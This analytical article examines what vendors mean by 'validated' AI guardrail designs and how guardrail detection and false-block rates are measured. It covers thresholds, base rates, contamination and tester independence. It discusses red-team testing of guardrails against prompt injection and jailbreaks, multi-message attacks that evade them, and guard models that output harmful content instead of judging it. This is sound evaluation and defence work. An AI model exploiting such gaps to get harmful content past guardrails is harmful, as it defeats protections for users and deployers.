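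Cisco also describes the tested configuration in uneven detail. It gives part numbers for the servers, so a reader can rebuild the hardware almost exactly. It also gives version numbers for the switch software, the monitoring software and OpenShift, the Red Hat platform that everything runs on. For AI Defense, the version column names only the deployment arrangement, "Hybrid Connector", so a reader cannot tell which release of the guardrail passed the tests.

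Cisco still deserves credit for publishing a failed test of its own product, explaining the cause, and describing an attack route that it had not closed. Almost every criticism above depends on facts that Cisco volunteered, and a vendor that published only a diagram and the word "validated" would have avoided all of them. The executive summary, where busy readers stop, is less candid. It cites TC-03, TC-05 and TC-06 but omits the failure in TC-04.

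Cisco uses the terms even more loosely in a marketing blog post about connecting AI Defense to NVIDIA's guardrail framework. It calls the Secure AI Factory a "validated reference architecture", merging two terms that are distinct in the case study, and tells customers they can deploy AI applications with confidence.

### Red Hat's patterns and models

Red Hat uses "validated" for two quite different things. A validated pattern is a package of code that installs a complete system on OpenShift, so a customer can reproduce it more easily than a design in a document. Red Hat's *What are validated patterns?* (2023) sorts the patterns into three tiers:

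- **Sandbox** patterns may still be in development, and their creators maintain them. Red Hat's automated testing does not cover them, and the company advises using the code with discretion.
- **Tested** patterns must go through tests at least once a quarter, on major cloud services and on at least two long-life versions of OpenShift. Automation is desirable but not compulsory.
- **Maintained** patterns must already be running at a customer's site and must work on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Red Hat also tests them against versions of its products that it has not yet released. They have to include at least three Red Hat technologies, a condition that has more to do with sales than with reliability.

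A pattern can have "validated" in its name while it is still unfinished and not covered by the company's automated tests, so a buyer has to ask which tier it is in.

Red Hat's *Validated patterns explained* distinguishes validated patterns from reference architectures on the grounds that the patterns come from real customer deployments and are kept up to date, while Cisco's contrast was about proof. Red Hat's approach has a clear advantage for anyone worried about change, because a quarterly test can catch an update that breaks the system, while the Atlanta results describe one build at one time. But the tests check whether the system installs and keeps working. None of the published requirements mentions attacks or detection rates, so a pattern that included a guardrail could reach the top tier with the threshold set so high that the guardrail blocked nothing. Red Hat distributes the patterns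 as community projects and supports only the Red Hat products in them that a customer subscribes to.

Red Hat's validated models are language models from other companies that it has tested and packaged. In early 2026, Red Hat said it had measured how fast each model ran on various kinds of hardware, so that customers could work out how much hardware to buy, and had checked that compressing a model did not make its answers less accurate. It said it had also scanned each package for known software vulnerabilities and signed it so that customers could detect tampering. Red Hat called all this guidance for planning rather than a general guarantee of performance.

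By September, with the release of Red Hat AI 3.5, Red Hat had begun to show how validated models in its catalogue score on Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that sends a model hostile prompts and checks the responses. The scores cover safety, toxicity and the exposure of personal data. The release also brought more than 20 newly validated models, according to the company's announcement in Pipeline, *Red Hat AI 3.5 Delivers Enterprise-Grade Safety and Observability*. A model that Red Hat validated in February may therefore come with different evidence from one it validated in September, although the label is the same.

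The scores make it easier for a buyer to choose between two models. But Red Hat also says the models arrive with the "safety work already done", which the scores can't support. The announcement gives no minimum score, so a model with a low score could still have the label. And the scanner tests the model on its own, without the shop's documents, refund tool or guardrails.

Some models also carry a label for validated tool calling. Red Hat's *Technology Preview features* explains that for these models the catalogue displays the exact settings a developer needs to make tool calls work. This is useful because a wrong setting can stop an agent from calling any tool. However, the label doesn't cover whether the model chooses the right action, so a labelled model could still cancel the wrong customer's order in a correctly formatted call.

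### NVIDIA's designs and its safety blueprint

NVIDIA publishes reference architectures that other companies turn into products. Its *Validated Full Stack AI Factories* lists Cisco, Dell, Lenovo, Red Hat and Supermicro as manufacturers that have "tested and validated" these designs. The list describes each company's offering in a sentence or two and includes no test results. The first entry is the Cisco Secure AI Factory, the product line that includes the Atlanta build. A buyer would have to read Cisco's case study to learn about the missing credential detector.

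Security products get the label in much the same way. NVIDIA has announced that software from nine companies, including Check Point, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, is now validated as part of its Enterprise AI Factory design. Palo Alto Networks describes its AI security product as validated on a particular NVIDIA server. Because that claim is tied to specific hardware, it most naturally means that the product runs properly on that server, and it shouldn't be read as a finding about how many attacks the product stops.

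One NVIDIA design, the blueprint Safety for Agentic AI, does come with security scores. It shows developers how to make an openly available language model safer. NVIDIA reports that the blueprint raised a model's "product security" score from 56% to 63% and its content safety score from 88% to 94%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Because the blueprint includes NeMo Guardrails, readers could easily make the mistake of crediting the guardrails with these gains.

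The guardrail software did not contribute to the rise from 56% to 63%, because NVIDIA compared the original model with the same model after further training. According to the instructions that NVIDIA (2025) published with the code, a developer evaluates the original model, trains it on safety examples, and evaluates it again. The developer can then run the trained model with NeMo Guardrails, but this step is optional. For the safety score, two guard models, one from NVIDIA and one from the Allen Institute for AI, judged whether the model's responses were harmful.

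The security score is also relative. NVIDIA takes it from the garak scanner and defines it as the percentage of probes, or sets of attacks, on which the model performs above average. If half of the attacks in a probe succeed against the average model, a model against which 45% succeed counts as a success on that probe. A score of 63% therefore does not mean that 63% of attacks failed, and a company could not use it to predict how often an attack on its own assistant would work.

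NVIDIA stopped maintaining the *Safety for Agentic AI* blueprint as of 22 April 2026 and now directs developers to separate products for scanning, guardrails and training data. The blueprint's page marks it as deprecated, meaning that NVIDIA advises against relying on it. The old measurements remain true of the model NVIDIA trained, but they are not a reason to choose the design today.

### Four kinds of evidence

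The tests behind these labels answer different questions, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Components work together | Does the whole system install and run? | Red Hat's patterns, most of Cisco's "Validated" grades |
| Performance and capacity | How fast is it, and how much hardware does it need? | Red Hat's model profiles, Dell's test results |
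| A guardrail is in the path and responds | Does the check run, and does it react to an obvious case? | Cisco's TC-03 to TC-06 |
| A guardrail detects at a known rate | What share of attacks does it stop, and how much legitimate traffic does it block? | In part, NVIDIA's test of NeMo Guardrails |

The most common evidence by far is that components work together, which is what vendors traditionally mean by a validated design. Cisco promises that its validated guides help ensure that products work together and help customers set expectations about performance. In an older overview, Cisco calls the designs a tested starting point from which customers build their own systems with their own settings. These promises are sensible for network equipment, because a customer whose switches can't exchange traffic has no network, and a laboratory can find that problem once for all customers.

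Performance and capacity figures are common too, especially from companies that sell hardware. Dell (2024), for example, updated a validated design for running language models with measurements of delay and throughput and advice on how much equipment to buy. Cisco's case study has no such figures because Cisco ran no load tests in Atlanta. Neither kind of evidence has much to do with safety, since a guardrail can be correctly installed and very fast while missing most of what it should stop.

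The third kind is much rarer, and among the designs described here only Cisco's has it. An engineer can easily produce it by running a few prompts with obvious answers and recording the results. TC-04 shows that even such a small test can reveal a serious gap.

None of these validated designs comes with a detection rate for its guardrail. Red Hat's Garak scores and the scores for NVIDIA's blueprint come closest, but both measure a model. Detection rates exist for guard models tested alone, such as the 18 that *TRACE* compared, but validations of complete designs rarely include them. In a complete design, the threshold, the policy and the position of the check all affect the result.

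The closest example is a test of NeMo Guardrails itself. NVIDIA measured how many policy violations a system detected as it added guardrails one layer at a time. The first layer raised detection from 75% to 83%, and further layers brought it close to 99%. The guardrails also added a half-second delay, nearly all of it from the first layer, and output fell gradually from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 13%. A buyer of a validated design would want this sort of evidence, along with a false-block rate. However, the results come from the vendor, which also chose the policies and the test conversations.

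The work involved probably explains part of the shortage. TC-03 needed two prompts, whereas measuring a detection rate takes hundreds of examples, and people have to agree on which ones the guardrail should stop. A detection rate would also be less useful to a company that sells one design to many customers. The Atlanta servers will behave much the same in another building, but a detection rate measured in Atlanta could change as soon as a customer switched on different detectors.

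## How a guardrail's performance is measured

To measure a detection rate, testers choose messages, label the ones the guardrail should stop, fix a threshold, score the guardrail's answers and estimate how far chance could have moved the result. Choices at any of these steps can change the rate by tens of percentage points, but buyers often see only the rate.

### Choosing the test cases

The test messages should resemble the ones the guardrail will process. But real traffic is private and contains few attacks, so most testers use public collections of prompts or write their own.

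*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a guardrail on a small, hand-written set of adversarial examples, which were meant to make the guardrail fail. The paper therefore warns against reading the two figures as rates for production traffic. They show how the guardrail fails, but finding out how often it fails in production would require sampling ordinary messages.

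Many test sets contain only attacks. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own small guard model for Russian and English with 34 others on 19 groups of tests. Seven of the groups had no harmless examples, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100% on them. Wang and colleagues complain that evaluations of jailbreak guardrails often overlook false blocks. Testers who count them use different methods. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found a usable false-block rate for only three of six published defences, each measured under different conditions.

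A guardrail's error rate depends on the form of the text as well as its content. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in clean text, but 26.2% when the testers simulated typing with the wrong keyboard layout. People who switch between Russian and English keyboards often make that mistake, and testing only on clean text would not have revealed the problem.

An average can also hide a weak category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the written rules of real platforms. Under Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A score for identity misrepresentation would matter much more than one for hate speech to the shop from the earlier examples, whose main worry is a customer who claims somebody else's order.

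### Deciding what counts as harmful

A test set needs a right answer for every message, but people who label messages often disagree. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark built from nine existing datasets. Three language models from different companies labeled each of its 32,460 conversations as safe or unsafe and named the type of harm in the unsafe ones. The models agreed completely on 20,133 conversations. Human annotators settled the other 12,327 (38%), though in some of those the models may have disagreed only about the type of harm.

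*Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared new labels from human annotators with the original labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset developers use to train and test guard models. The two sets of labels matched on 72.5% of prompts. The annotators changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the original labels were not simply too strict or too lenient.

Some of these disagreements are mistakes, but many come from differences in policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that each benchmark has its own definition of harm, and that changing a label to fit another policy does not make the original wrong. A test therefore partly measures how closely the guardrail's policy matches the labelers' policy.

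The mismatch between a test set's labels and a guardrail's policy can be large. The AI company Reflection checked ten public test sets against the policy of its own guard model. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 16% of the original labels conflicted with that policy. A guardrail that followed the policy perfectly would therefore have scored only about 84% on the original sets. A gap of two or three points between rival products on such a set means very little.

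Reflection sensibly removed the conflicting items before making its main comparison, but the two language models it used to decide which labels conflicted were also among the models being tested. It removed an item only if both models disagreed with the item's label, so the filter probably inflated their scores.

### Fixing the threshold

Testers usually run each guardrail at its default threshold, which makes products with different defaults hard to compare and can hide large differences between them. In Reflection's test on its own benchmark, its guard model and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had similar F1 scores for users' requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When the testers adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests, Reflection's model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

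Ovalle and colleagues explain that models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1. This leaves few useful thresholds in between, as with OpenAI's jailbreak judge.

Reflection had an advantage here because it wrote the policy, trained its model on it and built the benchmark, while most of the competing models were given the policy only in their instructions. But the method is good because it compares products at the same level of burden on legitimate users.

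The 5% limit also holds only for the test set the testers used to choose the thresholds. On other messages, the same threshold might flag 2% or 12% of the safe ones. Ovalle and colleagues tell users to set the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

### Scoring the answers

The software that runs a test can change the score even when the messages, labels and model stay the same. Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same 945 replies, about 61 of them harmful, with two different test programs. The second program recorded fifteen more false alarms and one more miss than the first. The false-block rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%, because almost 900 of the replies were safe, but precision fell from 0.689 to 0.568, because there were so few harmful replies to find.

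Some guard models also fail to give a clear answer. A tester can count such a case as a miss, count it as a block or leave it out. Oblakov and colleagues leave these cases out, which could inflate the score of a model that often fails to answer on difficult messages. However, they report how often each model failed to give a clear answer.

Evaluators must also choose whether to score the guardrail or the whole system. Wang and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that succeed, meaning the model also produces something harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks get past the shop's guardrail and the model refuses 15 of those. The guardrail's miss rate is 20%, but only 5% of attacks succeed. The 5% figure is the one that matters to the shop's customers. However, a vendor that advertised it as the guardrail's miss rate would be taking credit for the model's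 refusals, and a shop whose model refused fewer attacks would see more of them succeed.

### When the guardrail blocks every attack

When a vendor reports that its guardrail blocked every attack in a test, how much a buyer can conclude depends on the number of attacks.

Suppose the guardrail misses a share $m$ of all attacks and the testers draw $n$ attacks at random. The guardrail blocks any one of them with probability $1 - m$, so it blocks all of them with probability $(1 - m)^n$. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a perfect result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

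$$(1 - m)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This value is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a one in twenty chance of seeing no misses.

| Attacks sent, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

The bound is the highest miss rate consistent with the test result, not an estimate of the actual rate. A guardrail that blocks one attack probably doesn't miss 95% of the others, but one attack is too few to rule that out. For two blocked injections, the number Cisco seems to have sent in Atlanta, the bound is 78%. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer as the formula. If the guardrail misses a single attack, the testers need 93 attacks instead of 59 to keep the bound at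 5%.

All of this assumes that the testers drew the attacks at random from the attacks that matter. Suppose 80% of the attacks on the shop arrive in a single message and 20% unfold over several messages, and the guardrail stops all of the first group and none of the second. Testers who send 299 single-message attacks will record no misses and calculate an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, when the true rate is 20%. Sending 299 slight rewordings of one attack would be even worse, because the results would hardly be independent.

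In practice nobody has a complete list of attacks to draw from, so the bound applies, at best, to attacks like those in the test. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of a document on the statistics of AI tests, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks in general. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the testers could have happened to pick easy questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

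HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results show how misleading a narrow margin of error can be. The model missed 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections. If those had been random draws from all such attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 0.2%. But it missed about 12% of the same attacks when they were translated into English. The developers had assembled the Russian set themselves, and they found that at least 27.1% of it overlapped with the model's training data. More test cases would have narrowed the margin further without fixing either problem.

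Fixed test sets also overstate how well a guardrail will resist attackers who can keep changing their approach until something works.

### When attacks are rare

A guardrail with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. The table compares a set of 100,000 requests, where one in a thousand is hostile, with a test set of the same size, where half are hostile.

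| | Real traffic | Half-and-half test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 100 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Hostile requests stopped | 90 | 45,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 999 | 500 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 99% |

The guardrail is the same in both columns. On the test set, almost every block is justified. In real traffic, eleven of every twelve blocks hit a legitimate customer, simply because there are so many more legitimate customers to hit. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

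$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) work through the same numbers for systems that protect video calls against impersonators. With the error rates unchanged, precision falls from 47.6% when one call in a hundred is an attack to 0.9% when one in ten thousand is.

Reducing false blocks raises precision far more than catching more attacks does. If the guardrail caught all 100 hostile requests, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it instead wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests, precision would rise to 47%. Reflection's 5% limit looks generous because, at a base rate of one in a thousand, its model would flag about 64 safe requests for every harmful one it caught.

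Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what a block does. If a block only makes the shop's assistant ask the customer to confirm an order number, stopping 90 attacks is worth 999 extra questions in 100,000 requests. If a block ends the conversation, the shop will probably switch the guardrail off. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting some checks to high-stakes moments, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. For the shop, that might mean a strict check on cancellations and a lenient one on questions about delivery.

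Few companies know their base rate, so Ho and colleagues recommend calculating precision for a plausible range. They also warn against using a false-block rate measured on deliberately difficult examples. Oblakov and colleagues, for instance, pair harmful prompts about drugs with harmless ones about pharmacology. A guardrail may misclassify prompts like these and still correctly allow a question about a missing parcel.

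### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Nearly all these difficulties come up in one much-needed test of guard models on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten freely available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were prompts they should refuse and 510 were harmless. Most of the prompts came from public datasets. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, mostly as requests with a plausible professional or personal reason attached. (Young's counts for the individual sources add up to 1,545, so there is a slip somewhere in the table.)

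Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, with an accuracy of 85.3% on the full set. On the 145 new prompts its accuracy was 33.8%.

Young describes this as a gap of 57.2 percentage points, although 85.3 minus 33.8 is only 51.5. The full set includes the new prompts, which pull its average down. Young compares the new prompts with the 1,300 public ones alone, on which Qwen3Guard scored 91.0%. The figures are consistent:

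$$\frac{1300 \times 91.0\% + 145 \times 33.8\%}{1445} \approx 85.3\%$$

The larger gap is the fairer comparison because it keeps the two groups of prompts separate. But about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through will score worse on the new prompts even if it is no worse at recognising attacks.

This accounts for most of the fall in another model, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught 21.8% of all harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. With those rates on both the public and the new prompts, its accuracy would still have fallen by about 24 points, and Young reports a gap of 26.2. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall of about 3 points, so the mix can't explain its result. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, depending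 on how it handled the ten harmless new ones.

Young offers two explanations. The model may have overfitted, learning the typical wording of public test prompts instead of what makes a request harmful. Or the training data may have been contaminated with the test prompts or close copies of them, in which case the 91.0% partly measures memorization. Young says the study can't prove contamination, and that the new prompts may be a different kind of prompt.

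Other evidence makes both explanations believable. Contamination does happen. Besides the Russian overlap, Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of one public set of English prompts overlapped with their training data, and they flagged an NVIDIA model for a similar problem with the same dataset. But a model can also do badly on new material without having seen the old test. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-8B further on conversations from seven of GuardZoo's nine sources. Its F1 score was 91.3% on conversations from those seven sources that were kept out of training, but only 36.9% on the two sources left out altogether.

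That second fall looks as large as Young's partly because of the choice of score. Accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%. The F1 score tends to fall when harmful examples are rarer, and the published scores imply that more than half of the conversations from the familiar sources were harmful, compared with at most a quarter of those from the unfamiliar ones. Still, the experiment shows that unfamiliar sources alone can cause a substantial drop. Overfitting in this broad sense is probably the safer explanation for Young's result, though contamination may have contributed. To separate the two, somebody would have to search Qwen3Guard's training data for the public prompts, or write new prompts in the same style.

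A third possibility is that some of the new labels are debatable. In one of Young's examples, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family asks for a refund. A shop might want its assistant to refuse, but the message isn't harmful by ordinary standards, and a general-purpose guard model doesn't have the shop's return policy. Another example is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young's scoring apparently counts letting it through as an error. The annotators' close agreement shows only that they applied the same policy, not that Qwen3Guard was built to enforce it.

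Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for a group of 145 prompts, so even a generous allowance for chance leaves Qwen3Guard far below 91%. The margin matters more for small gaps and individual categories. The 6.5-point fall for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B could be chance, and several categories contain only ten prompts, so one answer moves the score by ten points. The margin also doesn't account for how Young chose the prompts, and Young acknowledges that the choice may have favoured styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

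The paper's recommendation to judge guard models mainly by the size of this gap goes too far, because a model that guessed at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young praises for having the smallest gap, was right about only half of the new prompts and wrongly handled about a third of the harmless prompts in the full set. Buyers need the detection and false-block rates on new prompts.

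The study also found a failure that a simple accuracy score would not show. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of cases, and a guard model from NVIDIA did so in 13.6%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material the model was supposed to block. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven versions of the instructions around each prompt. A deployer that changes those instructions may therefore see quite different error rates from those in the published test.

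### Official guidance and newer benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It is meant for deployers and outside testers as well as developers. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but can be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

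It makes sense for anyone testing a guardrail to follow the stages in this order. A team that starts with the objective will ask which attacks it needs to stop before it looks for a dataset. If it starts with a popular dataset instead, it may get precise results about attacks other than the ones it needs to stop.

The draft covers language models and agents in general, however, and the official documents still don't specifically address guardrails. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, has published its own best practices, but they exclude safeguard testing, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

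Two other NIST projects address problems described above. One is a testing programme that keeps its data secret so that developers can't train on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that process images as well as text, so it doesn't yet help buyers of guardrails. The other project, which is closer to validation, is a draft framework for assessing what AI systems do in the world. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced it in August, on the grounds that requirements and test methods vary a lot between uses.

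Ovalle and colleagues found that many guard models now score above 95% on several public benchmarks, and concluded that these benchmarks can no longer separate strong models from one another. Most of the same models scored much lower on Reflection's own, harder benchmark. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a score above 95% that does not distinguish its product from most of its rivals.

### Reading "1.4 times better detection"

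Vendors often describe an improvement without giving the starting rate. If "1.4 times better detection" means that the new detection rate is 1.4 times the old one, it could describe any of these results:

| Old detection rate | New detection rate | Misses per 100 attacks, old | Misses per 100 attacks, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 80 | 72 |
| 50% | 70% | 50 | 30 |
| 70% | 98% | 30 | 2 |

The first guardrail is still nearly useless, while the last is now very good. The old rate can't have been above about 71%, because the new one would then exceed 100%. Whatever the vendor used for comparison therefore missed at least about 29% of the attacks.

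The same result can also look small or large depending on whether the vendor reports the change in detections or in misses. In NVIDIA's test of layered guardrails, detection rose from 75% to nearly 99%, a factor of about 1.3, while misses fell from 25 per 100 to little more than one, a factor of roughly 20.

A buyer should ask which system the old rate came from. It might be an earlier version, a rival product or a model with no guardrail, which almost any guardrail would improve on. The buyer also needs the old and new false-block rates. In the shop's invented test, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 multiplied the detection rate by 1.5 and the false-block rate by 15.

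## Vendor testing and independent testing

Even when a vendor honestly reports its detection rate, false-block rate and threshold, it may have written every test message, configured every rival product and decided that the result was good enough to publish. Outside testers have less reason to favor the product, but they often can't get access to it, and when they do, they may configure it in a way that no customer would.

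### Degrees of independence

The ISO/IEC 17000 standard classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessment comes from the supplier, a second-party one from a customer or user, and a third-party one from anyone else. A vendor's benchmark of its own guardrail is first-party, a test on 1,000 old messages by a shop that uses it is second-party, and a university's comparison is third-party. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, an introduction from Britain's national standards body, treats all three as conformity assessment, so a test is not illegitimate just because the vendor ran it.

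These labels say little about who controlled the test, however. A consultancy is a separate organisation even if the vendor hires it, briefs it and hands it the prompts. IEEE (2005), in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, looks at control instead and divides independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the testers took no part in developing the product, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or check the ones they share with the developers.
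- Managerial independence means that the testers decide what to test, how and when, and can report what they find without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the testing budget, so the developers can't starve a test that is going badly.

Cisco's tests in Atlanta lacked technical independence, and the multi-message attacks that Cisco's own tool couldn't run went untested.

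IEEE also rates common arrangements by how much of each kind of independence they provide. In the strongest arrangement, a separate organisation has all three kinds, which regulations and standards generally require where an error could cause deaths. In a weaker one, the main contractor builds the system and also picks the testers, who report to it. A shop that hired one firm to build its assistant and arrange the testing would be in this position. Testing by the developer's own staff is weaker still, because colleagues can pressure the testers and the development group controls the money. A vendor's benchmark of its own guardrail can be no more independent than that. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software calls independence the most misunderstood feature of such testing and describes it as the testers' freedom to work without interference or restraint.

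A tester can be independent of the vendor without being impartial, and ISO (2020) treats impartiality as a separate term. A rival company, for example, is free of the vendor's control but profits if the vendor's product does badly.

Buyers can seldom inspect a tester's budget or reporting lines, but they can usually find out, or at least ask, who chose the test cases, who set the configuration and who could have stopped publication of the results. These details often explain a surprising score better than the tester's name does.

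### Thirteen products, seven tested

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) tried to compare the guardrail products on the market without vendors' help, but soon found they needed it. In 2024, the two University of Edinburgh researchers searched the web, code repositories, security forums and conference programmes for products that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. They found 13, all advertised as protecting against prompt injection. Four were open source, so the researchers could download them.

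The other nine were proprietary. Only four of their vendors offered a free trial, and some published so little documentation that the researchers had to work out the features from press releases. They tested seven products: the four open-source ones and those of Lakera, CalypsoAI and Microsoft. The paper's list of limitations mentions four proprietary products, but the results cover three. The six untested products may be better or worse than the seven tested. Vendors with weak products have the most to lose from an outside test, so a vendor's failure to respond is a slightly bad sign, but a small company may simply have ignored an email from a university.

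The researchers built a set of 500 prompts, of which 379 were attacks and 121 were harmless. They wrote some of the attacks by hand and generated the rest with three automated tools. The prompts were for four imaginary applications, including a translator and a banking assistant. The researchers ran each prompt alone and then again with the application's instructions in front of it, because a guardrail may receive either, depending on how a developer connects it. They also ran a public set of 662 prompts from the company Deepset, of which 263 were attacks. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to judge the same prompts.

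Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-block rate.

| Product | Prompt alone | With the application's instructions | Public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 6% | 71% / 14% | 71% / 1% |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60% / 12% | 56% / 36% | 41% / 1% |
| Vigil | 52% / 9% | 42% / 4% | 45% / 1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 39% / 0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% / 8% | 32% / 10% | 44% / 7% |
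| Rebuff | 84% / 68% | Timed out | 76% / 29% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 22% / 10% | 45% / 15% | 54% / 19% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 13% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 94% / 44% | 99% / 86% | 95% / 43% |

These scores are for 2024 products and are too old to use for choosing one now. They still show how much a result can change when the tester uses different conditions.

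Adding the application's instructions raised Lakera's detection rate from 50% to 71%. It also tripled the false-block rate of ProtectAI's product, from 12% to 36%, and slightly lowered that product's detection rate. A buyer who saw only the results without the instructions might reasonably have picked ProtectAI for its higher detection rate, while one who saw only the results with them would have picked Lakera. A vendor knows which kind of input its product expects, but an outside tester has to guess or, as Palit and Woods sensibly did, try both.

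The source of the attacks affected the results even more. With the instructions added, Lakera's product stopped every attack generated with the scanner Garak, but only 17% of those from another automated tool. Palit and Woods caution that these groups of attacks are small. Even so, a vendor that had tested only with Garak could truthfully have advertised a 100% detection rate.

The researchers write that all the tools detected attacks better on the public set, and suggest that its attacks were simpler or that vendors had trained on it. Their figures only partly support this. Accuracy, the share of all prompts a product gets right, rose for every product. But attacks made up 76% of the researchers' set and only 40% of the public one, so a product that let everything through would have been right 24% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. LangKit's canary scanner came close to doing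 that, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 61% while its detection rate fell from 13% to 2%. Compared with the prompts run alone, detection rose for four of the eight scanners and fell for the other four. The results are therefore weak evidence that vendors trained on the public set, though some may well have.

The test set's high share of attacks also makes precision look better than it would be in real use. With the instructions added, 94% of the prompts Lakera blocked were attacks, but if only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, that figure would fall to about 0.5%. Palit and Woods acknowledge that their set inverts the real proportions of attacks and harmless prompts, and that their prompts were inspired by researchers' attacks rather than those of real attackers.

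Palit and Woods report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge and given the application's instructions, failed to stop any of the handwritten attacks, and they use this result to argue that companies need separate guardrail products. The result appears to be a mistake. The percentages in the paper imply that there were 81 handwritten attacks. If the judge had missed all 81, it could have caught at most 79% of the 379 attacks, but its overall detection rate is 98.9%, which leaves about four misses. The published rate for one of the automated tools accounts for all four. Most likely, the judge stopped every handwritten attack and the reported figure is reversed. A stronger argument against using this judge is that it blocked 86% of the harmless prompts, according to the same table.

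Neither researcher had anything to gain from the mistake. Independence removes a motive to mislead, but independent testers can still make calculation errors, and readers can catch those errors only if the testers publish results in this much detail.

### When the tester sells guardrails

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare four products in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* and rank their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, first. They sampled 1,018 prompts from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. Staff then relabelled each prompt, marking 852 to be blocked and 166 to be allowed.

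| Product | Attacks and harmful requests stopped, of 852 | Harmless prompts allowed, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

The counts in the paper show how narrow DKnownAI's lead is. On harmless prompts, it beat Amazon's product by one prompt, so the order might have reversed if the labellers had changed their minds about one or two borderline cases. Nearly all the harmless prompts were borderline, because the staff had picked them out of collections of harmful ones. DKnownAI's lead over Lakera in detection is ten prompts, which may be due to chance.

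The vendor also decided what counted as a block. It counted any Azure severity above zero, the strictest possible threshold, but only high-confidence results from Lakera. The Azure rule tends to increase false blocks, and the Lakera rule tends to lower detection. Both choices are defensible, and there is no sign that Li and colleagues made them in bad faith. But a customer of either company could choose a different threshold, which might change the ranking.

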